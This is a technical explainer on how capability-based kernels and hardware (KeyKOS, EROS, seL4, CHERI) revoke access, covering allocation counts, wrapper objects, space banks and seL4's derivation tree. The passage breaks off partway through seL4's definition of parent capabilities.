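# How capability kernels and capability hardware revoke access: KeyKOS, EROS, seL4 and CHERI

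## What is a capability, and why is it hard to take back?

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object, such as a file, a region of memory, a running process or a printer, and grants the right to use it. A program can name a file only if it holds a capability for it, and can use the file only within the rights that the capability carries. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) traces the term to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Levy, in *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, compares a capability to a ticket or a key and says it usually contains an identifier for one object and the operations that the holder may perform on it. To write a record to a file, a program gives the system the record and the capability. The system needs only the capability to determine which file to write to and whether the program may write to it.

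Capability systems are about sixty years old, but the survey *SoK: Capability Operating Systems* (2026) finds no consensus even on what capabilities are for. A kernel is the innermost, most privileged part of an operating system. KeyKOS, its successor EROS, and the younger seL4 are kernels that control access through capabilities. CHERI builds capabilities into the processor, where they replace ordinary pointers. In all four systems, a program can copy a capability and pass the copy on, so each needs some form of revocation, a way to disable capabilities that others already hold.

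The familiar alternative is an access list, which the operating system keeps with each object. It names the users who may access the object, and the system checks it at every attempt. Revoking access means deleting a name from that one list, whereas with capabilities the same information is spread among the holders. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes a basic model in which nobody but the holder can remove a capability, not even the object's creator.

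### One chain of copies

Suppose program A can read and write a file. A gives B a read-only copy of its capability, and B gives a copy to C. Cohen and Jefferson describe this case in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, a paper on the capability system that Carnegie-Mellon University developed in the 1970s. Hydra programs exchange capabilities by leaving them in a shared object, and the giver can remove rights from the copy it leaves. If B gives C a capability for the object that A and B share, C can pick up whatever A leaves there without further help from B. A took no part in B's hand-over to C and may not know that C exists.

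The system may not have a record of a capability's copies either. Shapiro (2005) explained in *Why kernel REVOCABLE COPY is difficult* that a plain copy inside a kernel is fast because it moves bits from one location to another and allocates no storage. In *Coyotos*, Shapiro (2026) still asks for a "blind" copy that triggers no long or complicated work in Coyotos, the successor to EROS. The record is missing because the designers wanted sharing to take little work, and any scheme that restores it adds some work back.

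Could A send B a weaker capability as a replacement? Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, the thesis that still frames the subject, dealt with this early on. B may keep the old capability as well as the new one, so A has to assume that B now has the rights of both. On a mailing list for capability designers, Karp (2026), in *Delegation technologies*, could think of no system that weakens a capability after granting it, and gave this as the reason why revocation needs a mechanism of its own. (Redell had proposed a system that would do it.)

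The reasons for revoking access can be ordinary. Redell's examples are an employee who leaves a company and a renter who falls behind on the bill. Yet in most capability systems it is difficult even to determine who has access to an object, as Levy notes in *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*. Gligor (1979) therefore treated review and revocation together in *Review and Revocation of Access Privileges Distributed Through Capabilities*.

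### Where the copies live

The way a system prevents forged capabilities determines how much of it must be searched for copies. KeyKOS, EROS and seL4 use kernel-held capabilities, stored in tables that only the kernel can write. Programs refer to them indirectly. CHERI uses memory capabilities, which are pointers with bounds and permissions, stored alongside ordinary data in memory. A hidden bit called the validity tag marks each one as genuine, and no program can turn plain data into a capability by setting that bit. *Efficient and Provable Local Capability Revocation using Uninitialized Capabilities* stresses that this design lets capabilities replace pointers directly.

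A kernel can find the capabilities it holds more easily than those in tagged memory because it knows where they can be. Levy notes in *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* that a search covers only the capability tables if these are separate, but with tagged memory any segment might contain a capability. Shapiro estimates that more than half of the objects in a Coyotos system's memory are data pages, which cannot contain capabilities, so a scan can skip them. The kernel also carries out every copy of a kernel-held capability and can therefore record it, whereas a CHERI program copies memory capabilities with ordinary instructions that don't involve the kernel.

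Keeping capabilities separate from ordinary data makes programming harder. Programs in the KeyKOS family cannot store capabilities in main memory, a limitation that Shapiro (2025) calls "really painful" in *Hardware Coyotos variant?*. They also cannot naturally pass a capability as a parameter on the stack, which makes libraries that handle capabilities hard to write. Accessing memory through a capability table also performed poorly, according to LWN's report of a talk on CHERI by Carl Shaw. Hydra's designers accepted separate tables partly because their machine, a PDP-11, had no tags, and partly because keeping capabilities in one place made unreachable objects easier to find.

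### Severing, destroying, reclaiming

People use "taking back" for three different acts. Severing a capability ends one holder's access, but the object survives and other holders keep their access. Destroying the object ends everyone's access. Reclaiming the object's storage frees its memory or disk space and reuses it for something else.

In *Revocation vs destruction*, Shapiro (2005) explained to a colleague the difference between destroying an object and selectively revoking access to it, which had confused even experienced system builders. Destruction removes the object permanently, while selective revocation ends one person's access and leaves another's alone. In EROS, different parties hold these two powers. Anyone whose capability includes the object's own destroy operation can destroy it, and so can anyone able to destroy the source of its storage. The power to revoke access selectively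 belongs to whoever placed an intermediary between the holder and the object. Shapiro added that if you know what an object is, you can often say something about when it might disappear. He knew of no equally solid assurance about an intermediary that somebody else controls, so he wanted programs to be able to detect one.

An old capability can also give access to the wrong object. If the system destroys an object and gives its slot in the object table to a new one, any old capability that still points at the slot now gives access to the new object. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* describes two ways to prevent this. The system can leave the slot unused for as long as any capability for it exists, or it can find and disable all the old capabilities. So even a system that revokes access instantly may have to wait before it can safely reuse the slot.

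If storage stays allocated until every client has released it, a faulty or hostile client can keep it allocated forever. Reference counting does not prevent this, because the client only has to keep one reference. Shapiro's rule is that whoever supplies the storage must always be free to deallocate it. If doing so breaks a promise to someone, either the promise was a bad one or the wrong party supplied the storage.

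### What to ask of a revocation

Redell ended his survey of existing methods with a list of goals that covers most of the questions worth asking about any scheme.

Revocation can be total or selective. Total revocation cuts off every holder of the object at once. Selective revocation is difficult because a program can receive the same right twice. In one of Redell's cases, program D holds two capabilities for the same object, one from B and one from C. Revoking B's grant should disable only the capability that came through B, but a list of programs to cut off cannot express that. Such a list would also require the owner to know who gave what to whom inside other people's programs. Redell wanted selective revocation without this global knowledge.

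Revocation can be recursive. If B has passed a capability to C, and A recursively revokes B's access, then C loses access too, along with anyone to whom C passed the capability. A usually wants this, but it is a choice. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, point out that different treatments of the delegation chain give different revocation schemes.

Revocation can be immediate or delayed. Redell put immediate effect first among his goals. In a delayed scheme, the old capability keeps working for some time after the order to revoke it, and the length of that delay matters a great deal if the holder is hostile. Even immediate revocation cannot undo what B has already done with its access or recover information B has already obtained. Cohen and Jefferson point out that revoking access to a file is very different from revoking access to everything derived from its contents.

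Revocation can be permanent or reversible. Revocation by destruction is permanent. Hydra's designers wanted users to be able to revoke access and later restore it. They also built the opposite facility, called freezing, for users who need a guarantee that nobody will ever revoke a permission. Hydra's designers describe a mechanism for revocation, although Levy writes in his history that, of the systems he covers, including Hydra, only IBM's System/38 attempted it. The designers are the more reliable source on this point.

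Redell wanted every distributor of a capability to be able to revoke what it had distributed, and no more. If only an owner can revoke access, B needs the owner's power to cut off C, to whom B gave access, and that power also lets B cut off people who got their access from A. The power to revoke may itself be transferable, as when a landlord lets a collection agency lock out tenants. Shapiro (2005), in *Summary comparison table*, recorded that EROS allowed such transfers and that the L4 kernels of the time, from whose family seL4 comes, did not. A revocable copy in EROS could also outlive the program that sent it, provided that its storage did, whereas in those L4 kernels the copy was lost when the sender ceased to exist.

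### Four strategies

Designers have found four basic ways to revoke, and Redell's thesis already contains some version of each.

One way to make capabilities revocable is to record every derivation, so that the system can later find all the copies made from a capability. Each recorded copy needs an entry, and somebody has to supply the storage. Redell pictured the entries as a family tree in which each copy is a child of its original, and revocation affects a whole branch. seL4's derivation tree is such a record. Redell refined his version with two kinds of copy, one that shares its original's place in the tree and one that becomes a revocable child. He admitted that this forces the giver to decide early whom it might one day stop trusting. Storage is a worse problem. Shapiro warned that if the kernel supplies it, enough revocable copies will use it up, and then even privileged programs can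 make no more.

Another strategy is to search memory for the capabilities and disable them. Copying still takes little work, but revocation takes more as the amount of memory to search grows. The strategy began in systems where one program could control another. Redell cites Howard Sturgis's 1973 account of CAL, a system from the computer center at Berkeley, for a fixed hierarchy of control. A controlling program could search a subordinate's memory and weaken each capability it found there. But if the subordinate keeps running, the capabilities are "moving targets", and copies may already have spread to programs outside the controller's reach. To be certain, the system would have to stop all other activity and search everything, which Redell thought "somewhat impractical". CHERI's software makes the search practical partly by batching. *Capability Revocation*, a page from the wiki of the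 CheriBSD operating system, describes how freed memory waits in quarantine until the kernel revokes access to many allocations together, using a map with one bit for every 16 bytes.

A system can also revoke access with version numbers. It stores a number with the object and a copy in each capability, and refuses any capability whose number is out of date. Revocation itself takes very little work, but every use of a capability requires a comparison, and holders who should have kept their access lose it with everyone else and need new capabilities. In Redell's form of this method, an object's owner could change the object's identifier, which invalidated all outstanding capabilities in one step, and the owner received a new capability with the new identifier. Redell credited the idea to a source from 1969. KeyKOS and EROS use an allocation count in much the same way.

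The remaining strategy is to route use through a go-between. A keeps the real capability and gives B a capability for the go-between, which passes on B's requests until A tells it to stop. Every use then takes an extra step, and each separately revocable grant needs storage for its own go-between. Redell first considered using a full program, a "caretaker", but found that calling it could easily take more work than the memory access it guarded. He then shrank it to a tiny segment of memory containing one capability, which the system would follow automatically. Miller and colleagues, who trace their own version to him, point out that B still holds a valid capability for the go-between after revocation, as does C if B passed it on, but those capabilities no longer give the access they used to.

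In EROS, the go-between is a kernel forwarding object that its designers called a wrapper. Shapiro (2005), in *Wrapper design patterns*, reviewed how EROS had used wrappers and listed two uses. The storage allocator used them to destroy one account without destroying the rest, and a security monitor for KeyNIX used them to let messages pass to a higher security level while blocking replies. He could think of no other case where anyone had wanted a wrapper or selective revocation, and he found this so hard to believe that he delayed writing about it. This is one designer's recollection of his own line of systems, but it helps explain why EROS made plain copies fast and accepted extra overhead for revocable ones.

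## How do KeyKOS and EROS take back access to an object?

KeyKOS and EROS can revoke all access to an object by changing one number that the kernel stores with it. They can revoke a single holder's access only if someone has already placed a small forwarding object between that holder and the target. Neither method needs a record of who holds which capability, which is partly why both systems can copy capabilities quickly.

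KeyKOS was a commercial product that ran production applications on an IBM mainframe from January 1983 (Hardy, *KeyKOS Architecture*, 1985). EROS reworked the design as a research system. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* (Shapiro, Farber and Smith, 1996) describes a version that needed less than 64 kilobytes of privileged code.

Both systems build nearly everything from pages and nodes. A page contains ordinary data, 4,096 bytes of it in KeyKOS. A node has sixteen slots, each holding one capability. A running program also consists of nodes. *Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, lists three for each program: one for its registers, one for the capabilities it may use, and a root node that connects them. The program refers to a capability by slot number and never reads or writes its bits. A program's memory is a tree of nodes with pages at the ends. So a kernel that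 can revoke access to pages and nodes can revoke access to anything made from them.

KeyKOS and EROS store pages and nodes permanently on disk and use main memory as a cache for them, and neither has files in the usual sense. KeyKOS saved a snapshot of the whole system, including running programs, every five minutes, and after a crash everything resumed from the latest one. A capability can therefore sit in a slot on disk for years before anyone uses it, and revocation must work on it too.

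A crash can undo a revocation, because the system restarts from its last snapshot. If the machine crashes three minutes after A revokes B's access, and the system has taken no snapshot since the revocation, B has its access back after the restart. A program acting as A also returns to its state before the revocation, so it will probably revoke the access again. A person who gave the order by hand might not notice that it was undone.

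### One number for every holder

An EROS capability on disk fills four 32-bit words. It contains its type, a 48-bit identifier that gives the object's location on disk, and a 48-bit allocation count. That location may have many owners over the years, so the count records how many times the system has allocated it. The object also stores this count.

Suppose a page has identifier 5,000 and count 7. Every capability for it, on disk or in memory, contains the pair (5,000, 7). Revocation then goes as follows:

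1. The owner returns the page to the storage allocator that supplied it.
2. The count stored with the page goes up to 8. EROS's designers call this rescinding the object.
3. Somebody tries to use an old capability. The kernel finds page 5,000, compares 7 with 8, and refuses.
4. The kernel overwrites the stale capability with one that contains only the number zero and carries no authority.

In the meantime the allocator may have given the page to a new owner, whose capabilities contain (5,000, 8). The old owner cannot reach the new owner's data. The kernel has not searched for old capabilities, and it doesn't need to check a capability when a program copies it. A copy of a stale capability contains the same stale count, so it fails the same way when used. Brittle Kernel's *About Keys* describes the same approach in another kernel, with a "generation" in place of the count.

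The count must not run out. If it wrapped around to 7, a very old capability would work again and give access to whatever the page then contained. The original KeyKOS had only 16 bits for the count, which last a little over seven months at one increment per five-minute snapshot. A 24-bit count with a snapshot every minute lasts almost 32 years. With EROS's 48 bits, a program could destroy and recreate the same object a million times a second for almost nine years before the count ran out. Designers worked out ways to search the whole disk and reset old counts, but nobody built them because they were never needed.

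KeyKOS also performs total revocation automatically every time a program replies to a call. When one program calls another, the kernel creates a "resume" capability that the called program uses to reply. The called program may copy it or pass it to others, but it works only once. Hardy writes that after the first use, null capabilities replace all resume capabilities for the waiting caller, wherever they are held.

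### Capabilities already converted to pointers

Looking up an object by its disk location at every use would take too long. On first use, the EROS kernel finds the object through a hash table, reading it from disk if necessary. It then "prepares" the capability by replacing part of the identifier with a pointer to an entry in an object table, which in turn points to the object in memory. Later uses follow these two pointers and skip the search.

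Prepared capabilities point to a table entry instead of the object itself, so the kernel has to change only that entry when it destroys the object or moves it out of memory. If they pointed straight at the object, the kernel would have to find every such pointer. When an object in memory goes back to the allocator, the kernel marks the old entry as dead and gives the object a new one. Prepared capabilities still lead to the dead entry, so they fail at their next use. Shapiro and colleagues accepted the extra memory reference deliberately, because using a capability already means entering the kernel, and next to that, one more reference is "lost in the noise" on most machines. EROS's successor, Coyotos, kept the table. *Coyotos update/question*, a mailing-list post about its code, considers a substitute for pointers to the entries but rejects it because the extra arithmetic would slow the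 kernel noticeably.

Dead entries take up space until a low-priority background task, the scavenger, recovers them. It marks a set of dead entries, searches memory for capabilities that still point to them, converts those capabilities, and then frees the entries. Security doesn't depend on when this search finishes, because the capabilities have already stopped working. Its speed could still affect performance, because the table has a limited size and a program that quickly creates and destroys objects leaves dead entries in it.

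Access through page tables is harder to revoke, because the processor uses them to translate a program's addresses into physical memory without involving the kernel. When a program first accesses a page, the kernel walks the tree of nodes and pages that makes up the program's address space and writes the result into a page table entry. That entry contains no allocation count, so if the kernel only raised the page's count, a program that had already mapped the page could still read and write it.

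The kernel keeps a depend table, which records the page-table entries it has built from each object. When it destroys an object, it uses the table to find and clear those entries. These systems keep no other record of where access has gone, and the table covers only memory mappings currently in use. It works much like the mapping database of the L4 kernels.

The kernel finds an object's mappings through the depend table, a hash table whose limited size also limits the time needed to clear those mappings. In EROS, each bucket has room for 33 ranges of page-table entries. If a bucket is full when the kernel needs to add a mapping, the kernel removes an existing one. The program that loses its mapping still has its capability, and the kernel rebuilds the page-table entry when the program next touches that memory. An overflow therefore slows programs down but never leaves a mapping that the kernel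 cannot find.

A hostile program can cause overflows on purpose to slow others down. The overflow was also part of a communication channel in the KeyKOS and EROS specifications, which CapROS and Coyotos later corrected. For revocation, though, the fixed size is a good tradeoff because an overflow reduces speed without weakening the guarantee.

### Cutting off one client out of three

An allocation count cannot distinguish between holders, so cutting off a single client takes a forwarding object, which in EROS is the wrapper.

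A wrapper is a node that the kernel treats specially. According to Shapiro, it holds one slot for the target capability, a field for a word of data, and control bits that determine what the kernel adds to each message. When a client uses its capability for the wrapper, the kernel forwards the message to the target. With one control bit set, the kernel also puts the wrapper's data word into the message, so the server can identify which wrapper the message came through. Another bit lets the server get back a capability for the wrapper's own node.

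The client's capability only lets the client send messages through the wrapper. The client cannot read the target or any other field. The creator keeps a different capability that gives full control over the same node, and can use it to change the target or destroy the wrapper.

Suppose an editor, an indexer and a backup program all use the same file through a file server. The server gets three nodes from its storage allocator and makes each into a wrapper whose target is the server. It puts a different data word in each wrapper, pointing to its record for that client. These records might show, for example, that the editor may write and the other two may only read. The server then sends each client a capability for that client's wrapper and keeps the three node capabilities.

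To read the file, the indexer sends a request through its wrapper. The kernel adds the data word, and the server looks up the indexer's record and replies. If the indexer gives a copy of its capability to a helper program, the helper can also read the file, and the server can't distinguish the helper's requests from the indexer's.

Later the server destroys the indexer's wrapper. This raises the node's allocation count, so both the indexer's capability and the helper's copy stop working, even if the server has no record of the helper. The editor and the backup program keep their access because their messages go through other wrappers. If the editor and the indexer had shared a wrapper, the server could only have cut off both.

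In this example, the server could instead have changed its own records and refused every request that arrived with the indexer's data word. Destroying the wrapper also frees the node and stops requests before they reach the server. A wrapper helps most when the person who wants to revoke access does not control the server's code.

Shared memory has no server that can refuse a client's access, but an extra node in the client's address-space tree can serve the same purpose as the wrapper. When the owner destroys that node, the kernel uses the depend table to find the page-table entries built through it.

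### Who can revoke, and what the holder can find out

In EROS, an ordinary capability conveys control of the wrapper, so its holder can copy it. The file server could give a security monitor a copy of the capability that controls the indexer's wrapper, and either of them could then cut off the indexer's access. According to Shapiro, a program on the L4 kernels of the time could transfer the right to revoke to another program but couldn't share it. He objected that this made one right behave differently from all the others. He proposed giving L4's internal record of each grant its own capability, which he thought would require substantially rethinking L4's design.

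In EROS, the creator of a wrapper can suspend access as well as end it, by pointing the wrapper at nothing and later pointing it back at its original target. This comes close to the reversible revocation Redell had wanted. But the creator could also point the wrapper at a different server without telling the client.

An EROS program can verify what kind of object it has before relying on it, but this works through a wrapper only in special circumstances, because the wrapper's target may change after the check. This was another reason Shapiro wanted wrappers to be detectable. KeyKOS's designers had taken the opposite view. A KeyKOS program generally cannot tell whether a capability it holds leads straight to an object or through something else, and Rajunas and colleagues present this as a normal property of the system. Whoever is revoking access may well prefer that the client can't tell,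 though the client would rather know.

### What the forwarding object is called

KeyKOS and EROS use different names for the object that lets an owner take back access. *Security in KeyKOS* refers only to an "intermediate object" in the access path, which the owner can later destroy. This object can be another program or, for memory, a node. EROS uses a wrapper, which is a specific kernel mechanism with its own type of capability.

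Charles Landau, who co-wrote the KeyKOS paper, leads CapROS, the continuation of EROS. Its documentation refers readers to the EROS papers and describes the two architectures as mostly similar. The term "forwarder key" for the revocation device appears in the notes of capOS, a separate project. Those notes are second-hand, so assuming that every wrapper field and control bit carried over to CapROS unchanged would be risky. In Coyotos, Shapiro planned to drop the two spare fields and probably to replace wrappers with another mechanism.

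Earlier implementations allowed one wrapper to point to another, up to a fixed depth, but the EROS of 2005 did not. To give its helper access that the indexer itself could revoke, the indexer would have to run a small forwarding program, because it could not put a second wrapper in front of the first. This made Redell's goal that every distributor should be able to revoke what it has passed on harder to meet in that version of EROS than the basic idea suggests.

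### What gets past a forwarding object

A forwarding object controls the messages that go through it, but those messages can contain capabilities. Rajunas and colleagues warn that if the two sides can exchange capabilities, nobody can sever the connection between them.

Suppose an administrator puts a wrapper between a client and a directory server. The client asks for a file, and the server replies with a capability for the file itself. The reply doesn't have to pass through the wrapper, because it travels over the client's resume capability. If the administrator then destroys the wrapper, the client can no longer ask the directory for anything, but it still has the file. The server might also, by mistake or on purpose, send the client a direct capability for the server, which would make the wrapper useless.

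A KeyKOS paper recommends prohibiting the exchange of capabilities when revocation must be certain. It says that in some cases an intermediary that monitors the exchange is enough. The security monitor for KeyNIX, the version of Unix that ran on KeyKOS, worked this way. It held the real capability, copied messages across, and blocked capabilities that could open an uncontrolled channel.

Clients can also get past a wrapper by cooperating. If the editor gives the indexer a copy of its own capability, the indexer can use the file again. The server can stop this only by revoking the editor's access too.

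### Destroying the storage a subsystem runs on

Often the aim is to remove a program and everything it has created. KeyKOS and EROS do this through the space bank, the allocator that supplies pages and nodes. Banks form a hierarchy, in which a user can create a bank beneath their own. Anyone who can destroy a bank can also destroy the objects that the banks beneath it supplied.

To run a program you don't trust, you create a new bank and build the program from that bank's storage, including its memory, its capability slots and any processes it starts. When you destroy the bank and its contents, the allocation counts of all those pages and nodes go up, so every existing capability for them fails, including copies the program gave to other programs. The bank tracks the storage allocated from it, so you don't need to keep a list of what the program created.

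Shapiro explains that EROS implements banks with the same wrappers that it uses for clients. One permanent process, the prime space bank, handles requests to all the banks. Each bank capability is a wrapper whose target is that process and whose data word points to the record of one bank. A request to destroy a bank also gives the process a capability for the wrapper's node, so it can remove that bank and leave the others running.

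Destroying a bank removes the capabilities that the program kept in its own nodes, but not copies held in nodes from other banks. If the program gave an outside program a copy of its capability for your mailbox, that copy still works. If a server used its own storage to do something for the program, that storage remains in use until the server releases it.

In EROS, clients supply the storage that a server uses for their objects. A client passes the server a space bank, and the server allocates the client's objects from it. Matthieu Lemerre, a GNU Hurd developer, said in an exchange with Shapiro that when the client goes away, every object allocated for it does too, without the server being notified.

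Revoking storage can harm a server that is halfway through writing to it. Shapiro considered page faults a smaller problem than returning the server's own data structures to a consistent state. Lemerre had suggested letting clients supply the thread that does the work, so that only their own thread would fail. Shapiro objected that such a thread could take a lock inside the server and die before releasing it. He wrote that computer science had been looking for a general way to recover from that for forty years. EROS had a ready-made "trusted buffer object" for sharing memory between client and server, so a server did not have to solve the whole problem itself.

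### The cost of each method

Revoking all access to an object takes very little work at the time of the request. The kernel increments one number, changes one table entry if the object is in memory, and does a bounded amount of work on page tables. A bank with many objects must repeat this for each of them.

Selective revocation requires more resources, mostly at the time of the grant. In EROS, each separately revocable grant takes at least one node. A node has sixteen 16-byte slots, or 256 bytes, plus a header, so a million grants would need about a quarter of a gigabyte. That is little memory today, but far more than the 16 megabytes in the PC on which Shapiro and colleagues measured their object cache in 1996.

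Setting up a wrapper also takes several messages between programs, for example to get the node from a space bank. Shapiro named this setup as the design's main problem. After that, the kernel forwards each request itself, without running another program. In KeyKOS, the intermediary could be a full program. Rajunas and colleagues put a transfer of control between programs at about 200 IBM 370 instructions. An intermediary can pass the caller's resume capability along with the request, so that the server replies directly to the caller. The intermediary then adds one transfer plus whatever work it does itself. Rajunas and colleagues called revocation by indirection "only slightly more expensive" than destroying the object.

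Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999), in *EROS*, compared basic operations in EROS, such as sending a message between programs, with similar operations in Linux. They found performance generally comparable, contrary to a widespread belief that capabilities and permanent storage would make a system slow. These were microbenchmarks, which time one operation at a time, so they don't show how a system with thousands of wrappers would perform. According to CapROS's documentation, the EROS performance data don't apply to CapROS. Heiser (2002), in lecture notes on EROS, remarked that there were no data on how using indirection to enforce a security policy affects performance.

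### Should the kernel make revocable copies itself?

In October 2005 the Hurd's developers were planning to build on L4, and Shapiro joined their mailing list to argue about the choice of kernel. The discussion soon turned to what should happen when one program gives another a capability. Shapiro opened that topic with *Comparing "copy" and "map/unmap"* (Shapiro, 2005), where he admitted at the start that he had a very strong view.

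In EROS the basic operation is a plain copy. The recipient's capability is equal to the sender's, and the sender has no further hold over it. L4.sec, the L4 design then under development in Dresden, had "map" instead. Mapping gives the recipient a subordinate capability, the kernel records where it came from, and the sender can later "unmap" it. Every grant is revocable without any preparation. (seL4 keeps a record of derivations too.)

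Shapiro thought that EROS and L4 would revoke the same number of capabilities equally fast. They differ in what they need to make a revocable copy. L4's kernel stores a record for each mapping in its own memory, which a program can exhaust. In EROS, the program that wants a revocable grant has to supply the node. Shapiro's group had a rule that whoever allocates something must supply the resources for it, and he wrote that wherever they had broken this rule, they had found a successful attack on the system.

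Shapiro (2005) also objected that if a capability is mapped from A through B to C, C's access depends on A and B for as long as C uses it. Either might revoke it out of malice or simply exit, which in L4.sec would remove the capabilities it had passed on. C may not even know that A exists. Shapiro stated semi-formally that a revocable capability works only as long as nobody uses any of the revocation rights created along the chain, the storage survives, and the original object behaves correctly. An object's creator can usually control who has the original capability, but nobody can control in general who ends up with the revocation rights, because strangers create and distribute them.

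Memory managers already had this problem in L4. Suppose program A shares a page with program B, and each has a different memory manager. When A's manager takes the page back to move it to disk, B loses the page too. B's manager has no record of where the page came from and cannot restore it. According to Shapiro, builders of real L4 systems either used one manager for both programs, gave the two managers a common parent that could handle recovery, or never took pages back.

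A central server that everyone trusts could provide plain copies on top of mapping. A gives B a mapping, B sends it to the server, and the server returns an equivalent capability that A can't revoke. This takes at least three messages per copy. The server must also track every new object and store a capability for each, which makes it an obvious target for attacks that exhaust its storage.

The L4 developers did not accept all of these conclusions. Espen Skoglund disputed Shapiro's claim that adding plain copies to L4 would be very difficult, saying it would take a few lines of code. In the same dispute, Bernhard Kauer, who worked on L4.sec, told the list that he believed systems could do without a copy operation, and that if he was wrong, he would have to write about 30 lines of code. He saw no functional argument for copying, only the performance argument that mapping a return path for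 every call would be too slow.

Skoglund (2005) also questioned what a recipient gains from an equal copy. If C worries about losing its access, it has to trust everyone who can revoke the capability it receives. If somebody C doesn't trust can revoke B's capability, they can revoke an equal copy of it too, so C is no safer. If C doesn't worry about this, L4 can simply add the copy operation. Skoglund suspected that Shapiro had never really had to deal with long chains of revocable copies, because EROS programs mostly made plain copies.

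Shapiro agreed with nearly all of it. His one reservation was that C can run into trouble without being paranoid, because ordinary faults and exits are enough to cause it.

Skoglund's suspicion also weakens Shapiro's argument from experience. Shapiro pointed to thirty years of successful use of plain copies and wrote that most transfers between programs in KeyKOS and EROS were not meant to be revoked. But plain copies were easy to make in those systems and revocable ones laborious, so programmers had good reason to avoid designs that needed revocation. Shapiro acknowledged that the Hurd might need revocation more often if its servers grew larger and trust between them became less equal.

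Lemerre favored mapping for its speed. If revocable grants became common, for instance when clients lend memory to servers, the kernel could make them faster than a wrapper could. He also thought that losing a communication capability did little harm, since a client only had to be ready for an error. A program in the middle of a chain could exit safely after using L4's "grant" operation, which hands a capability over completely. Shapiro replied that this would help only if every transfer in the chain were a grant, which the recipient couldn't verify. If every transfer were a grant, two programs could also never hold the same capability at once. He argued that whether several programs may share an object should be decided separately from who may revoke access to it.

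The claim that plain copies require a central server looks weak. It holds only if the kernel lacks a copy operation, and the L4 developers could add one. The argument about storage is much stronger. To make a revocable copy quickly, the kernel must allocate a record during the copy, and someone has to supply the memory for it. Both teams had considered having user programs supply kernel memory. Shapiro liked the idea but was not convinced he could formally verify a kernel that used it, and nobody in the exchange showed how to build one.

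### The wrapper has to be there first

The main weakness of the EROS approach is that a forwarding object can only revoke access that went through it from the beginning. If the file server gives the indexer a plain capability and later needs to revoke it, adding a forwarding object doesn't help, because the indexer can keep using the capability it already has. The server would have to destroy the object itself and hand out new capabilities to everyone who should keep access.

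In his first message, Shapiro listed this need for planning as the drawback of plain copying. He withdrew the criticism a week later, arguing that any system with both kinds of copy makes the sender choose between them, and that a wrong choice can do damage in every such system. That is true, but the damage differs. A careless sender in L4 keeps a power to revoke that it may never need, at some risk to the recipient, while a careless sender in EROS permanently gives up the power to revoke selectively.

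One remedy is to leave the choice to a trusted program instead of individual programs. Heiser's notes describe such a program, called a reference monitor, which mediates transfers of capabilities and inserts forwarding objects as it does so. When the policy changes, the monitor destroys the forwarding objects that provide access the policy no longer allows. Shapiro thought that EROS could in principle do something similar for every capability that passes from one user to another. Within a single user's programs, each sender would still have to decide in advance which recipients it might later need to cut off.

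## How does seL4 find and remove derived capabilities?

seL4 keeps a record of which capabilities derive from which, and stores it in the same slots that hold the capabilities. To revoke access, the kernel follows the record from a capability to the copies made from it and deletes them one at a time. A revoked EROS capability stays in its slot until somebody tries to use it, but a revoked seL4 capability is gone.

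The argument on the Hurd mailing list depended on who supplies the memory for such a record. In seL4, user programs supply it. The *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026) explains that the kernel sets aside memory for its own code, data and stack when it boots, then gives the first program capabilities for the rest as untyped memory, which is memory that has not yet been made into kernel objects. An operation called retype turns untyped memory into objects. Every thread, every page and every slot that can hold a capability comes from some program's untyped memory.

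### Slots and the operations on them

A slot is either empty or holds one capability. Slots are grouped in tables called CNodes, and whoever creates a CNode chooses its size, which must be a power of two. Each slot takes 16 bytes on a 32-bit machine and 32 bytes on a 64-bit one. A CNode can hold capabilities for other CNodes, so a program can reach many tables from the one it starts with. The program refers to a capability by the address of its slot, much as a KeyKOS program uses a slot number.

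Five operations matter for revocation:

- Copy fills an empty slot with another capability for the same object.
- Mint does the same, and can also stamp the new capability with a badge if the object is an endpoint, which is where threads exchange messages. The badge is a number that the kernel delivers with each message, so a server can distinguish its clients.
- Move transfers a capability to another slot.
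- Delete empties one slot.
- Revoke deletes everything derived from the capability in a slot, but leaves that capability in place.

Neither copy nor mint can add rights. If a program requests more rights than the source capability has, the kernel silently grants only those the source has.

A program performs all five through a capability for the CNode that contains the slot, so two programs that hold capabilities for the same CNode can share the power to revoke. Shapiro had complained that the L4 kernels of 2005 allowed a program to transfer this power but not to share it. A shared CNode exposes all its slots to both programs, though, so a careful owner would put the capability in a separate, small CNode.

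seL4 limits the copying of some types of capability. According to Grosvenor and Walker, a program can't copy a reply capability, which lets a server answer one call, or the capability that controls interrupts. It can copy an untyped capability only if nothing derives from it yet, and a page-table capability only while the table is mapped.

### A tree stored as a list

Retype, copy and mint each add an entry to the derivation tree. Grosvenor and Walker also list a fourth operation, mutate, although they describe it as moving a capability without copying it. seL4 stores the tree in memory as a doubly linked list. Jones (2018), in *Languages & Low-Level Programming*, a lecture at Portland State University, explains that a capability can have any number of children, so an ordinary tree would need unlimited storage for each entry and an unlimited stack to traverse. A list needs only two links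 per entry, whatever the shape of the tree.

Each capability's descendants come directly after it in the list. The kernel inserts a copy next to its source. To move a capability, it writes the contents into the new slot and redirects the links of the two neighbors. Neither operation requires a search. Earlier L4 kernels used the same technique to record memory mappings, according to Jones.

The links are stored in the slot, so they need no memory beyond what the program supplied for the slot itself. In Jones's simplified layout for a 32-bit machine, a capability takes two words for the object and its settings and two for the links, so half of each slot is bookkeeping, even for capabilities that nobody will ever revoke. EROS avoids this overhead but uses a whole node for each separately revocable grant. To be able to cut off clients individually, an seL4 server needs one extra slot per client,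 which on a 64-bit machine is about an eighth of the size of an EROS node.

A plain list doesn't show where one capability's descendants end. Jones's teaching kernel, HAL4, solves this by storing a depth number in every entry, but seL4 doesn't store one. Indan Zupancic (2024) explained on the seL4 mailing list that seL4 works out which entries are children from the type and data of the capability and its object. A function in the source code tests whether one entry is the parent of another. In a follow-up, Zupancic (2024) said this function should cover all cases and that, as far as he knew, there was no detailed design paper.

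There is a precise definition, however, in General Dynamics C4 Systems' *CSpace* (2014), part of the formal specification of what the kernel must do. A capability P is the parent of a new capability Q if three conditions hold:

1. P is an original. The kernel marks a capability as an original if it came into being together with its object, if it is for untyped memory, or if minting has just given it a new badge.
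2. Q is for the same object as P. If P is for untyped memory, Q's object must lie entirely within P's range of addresses.
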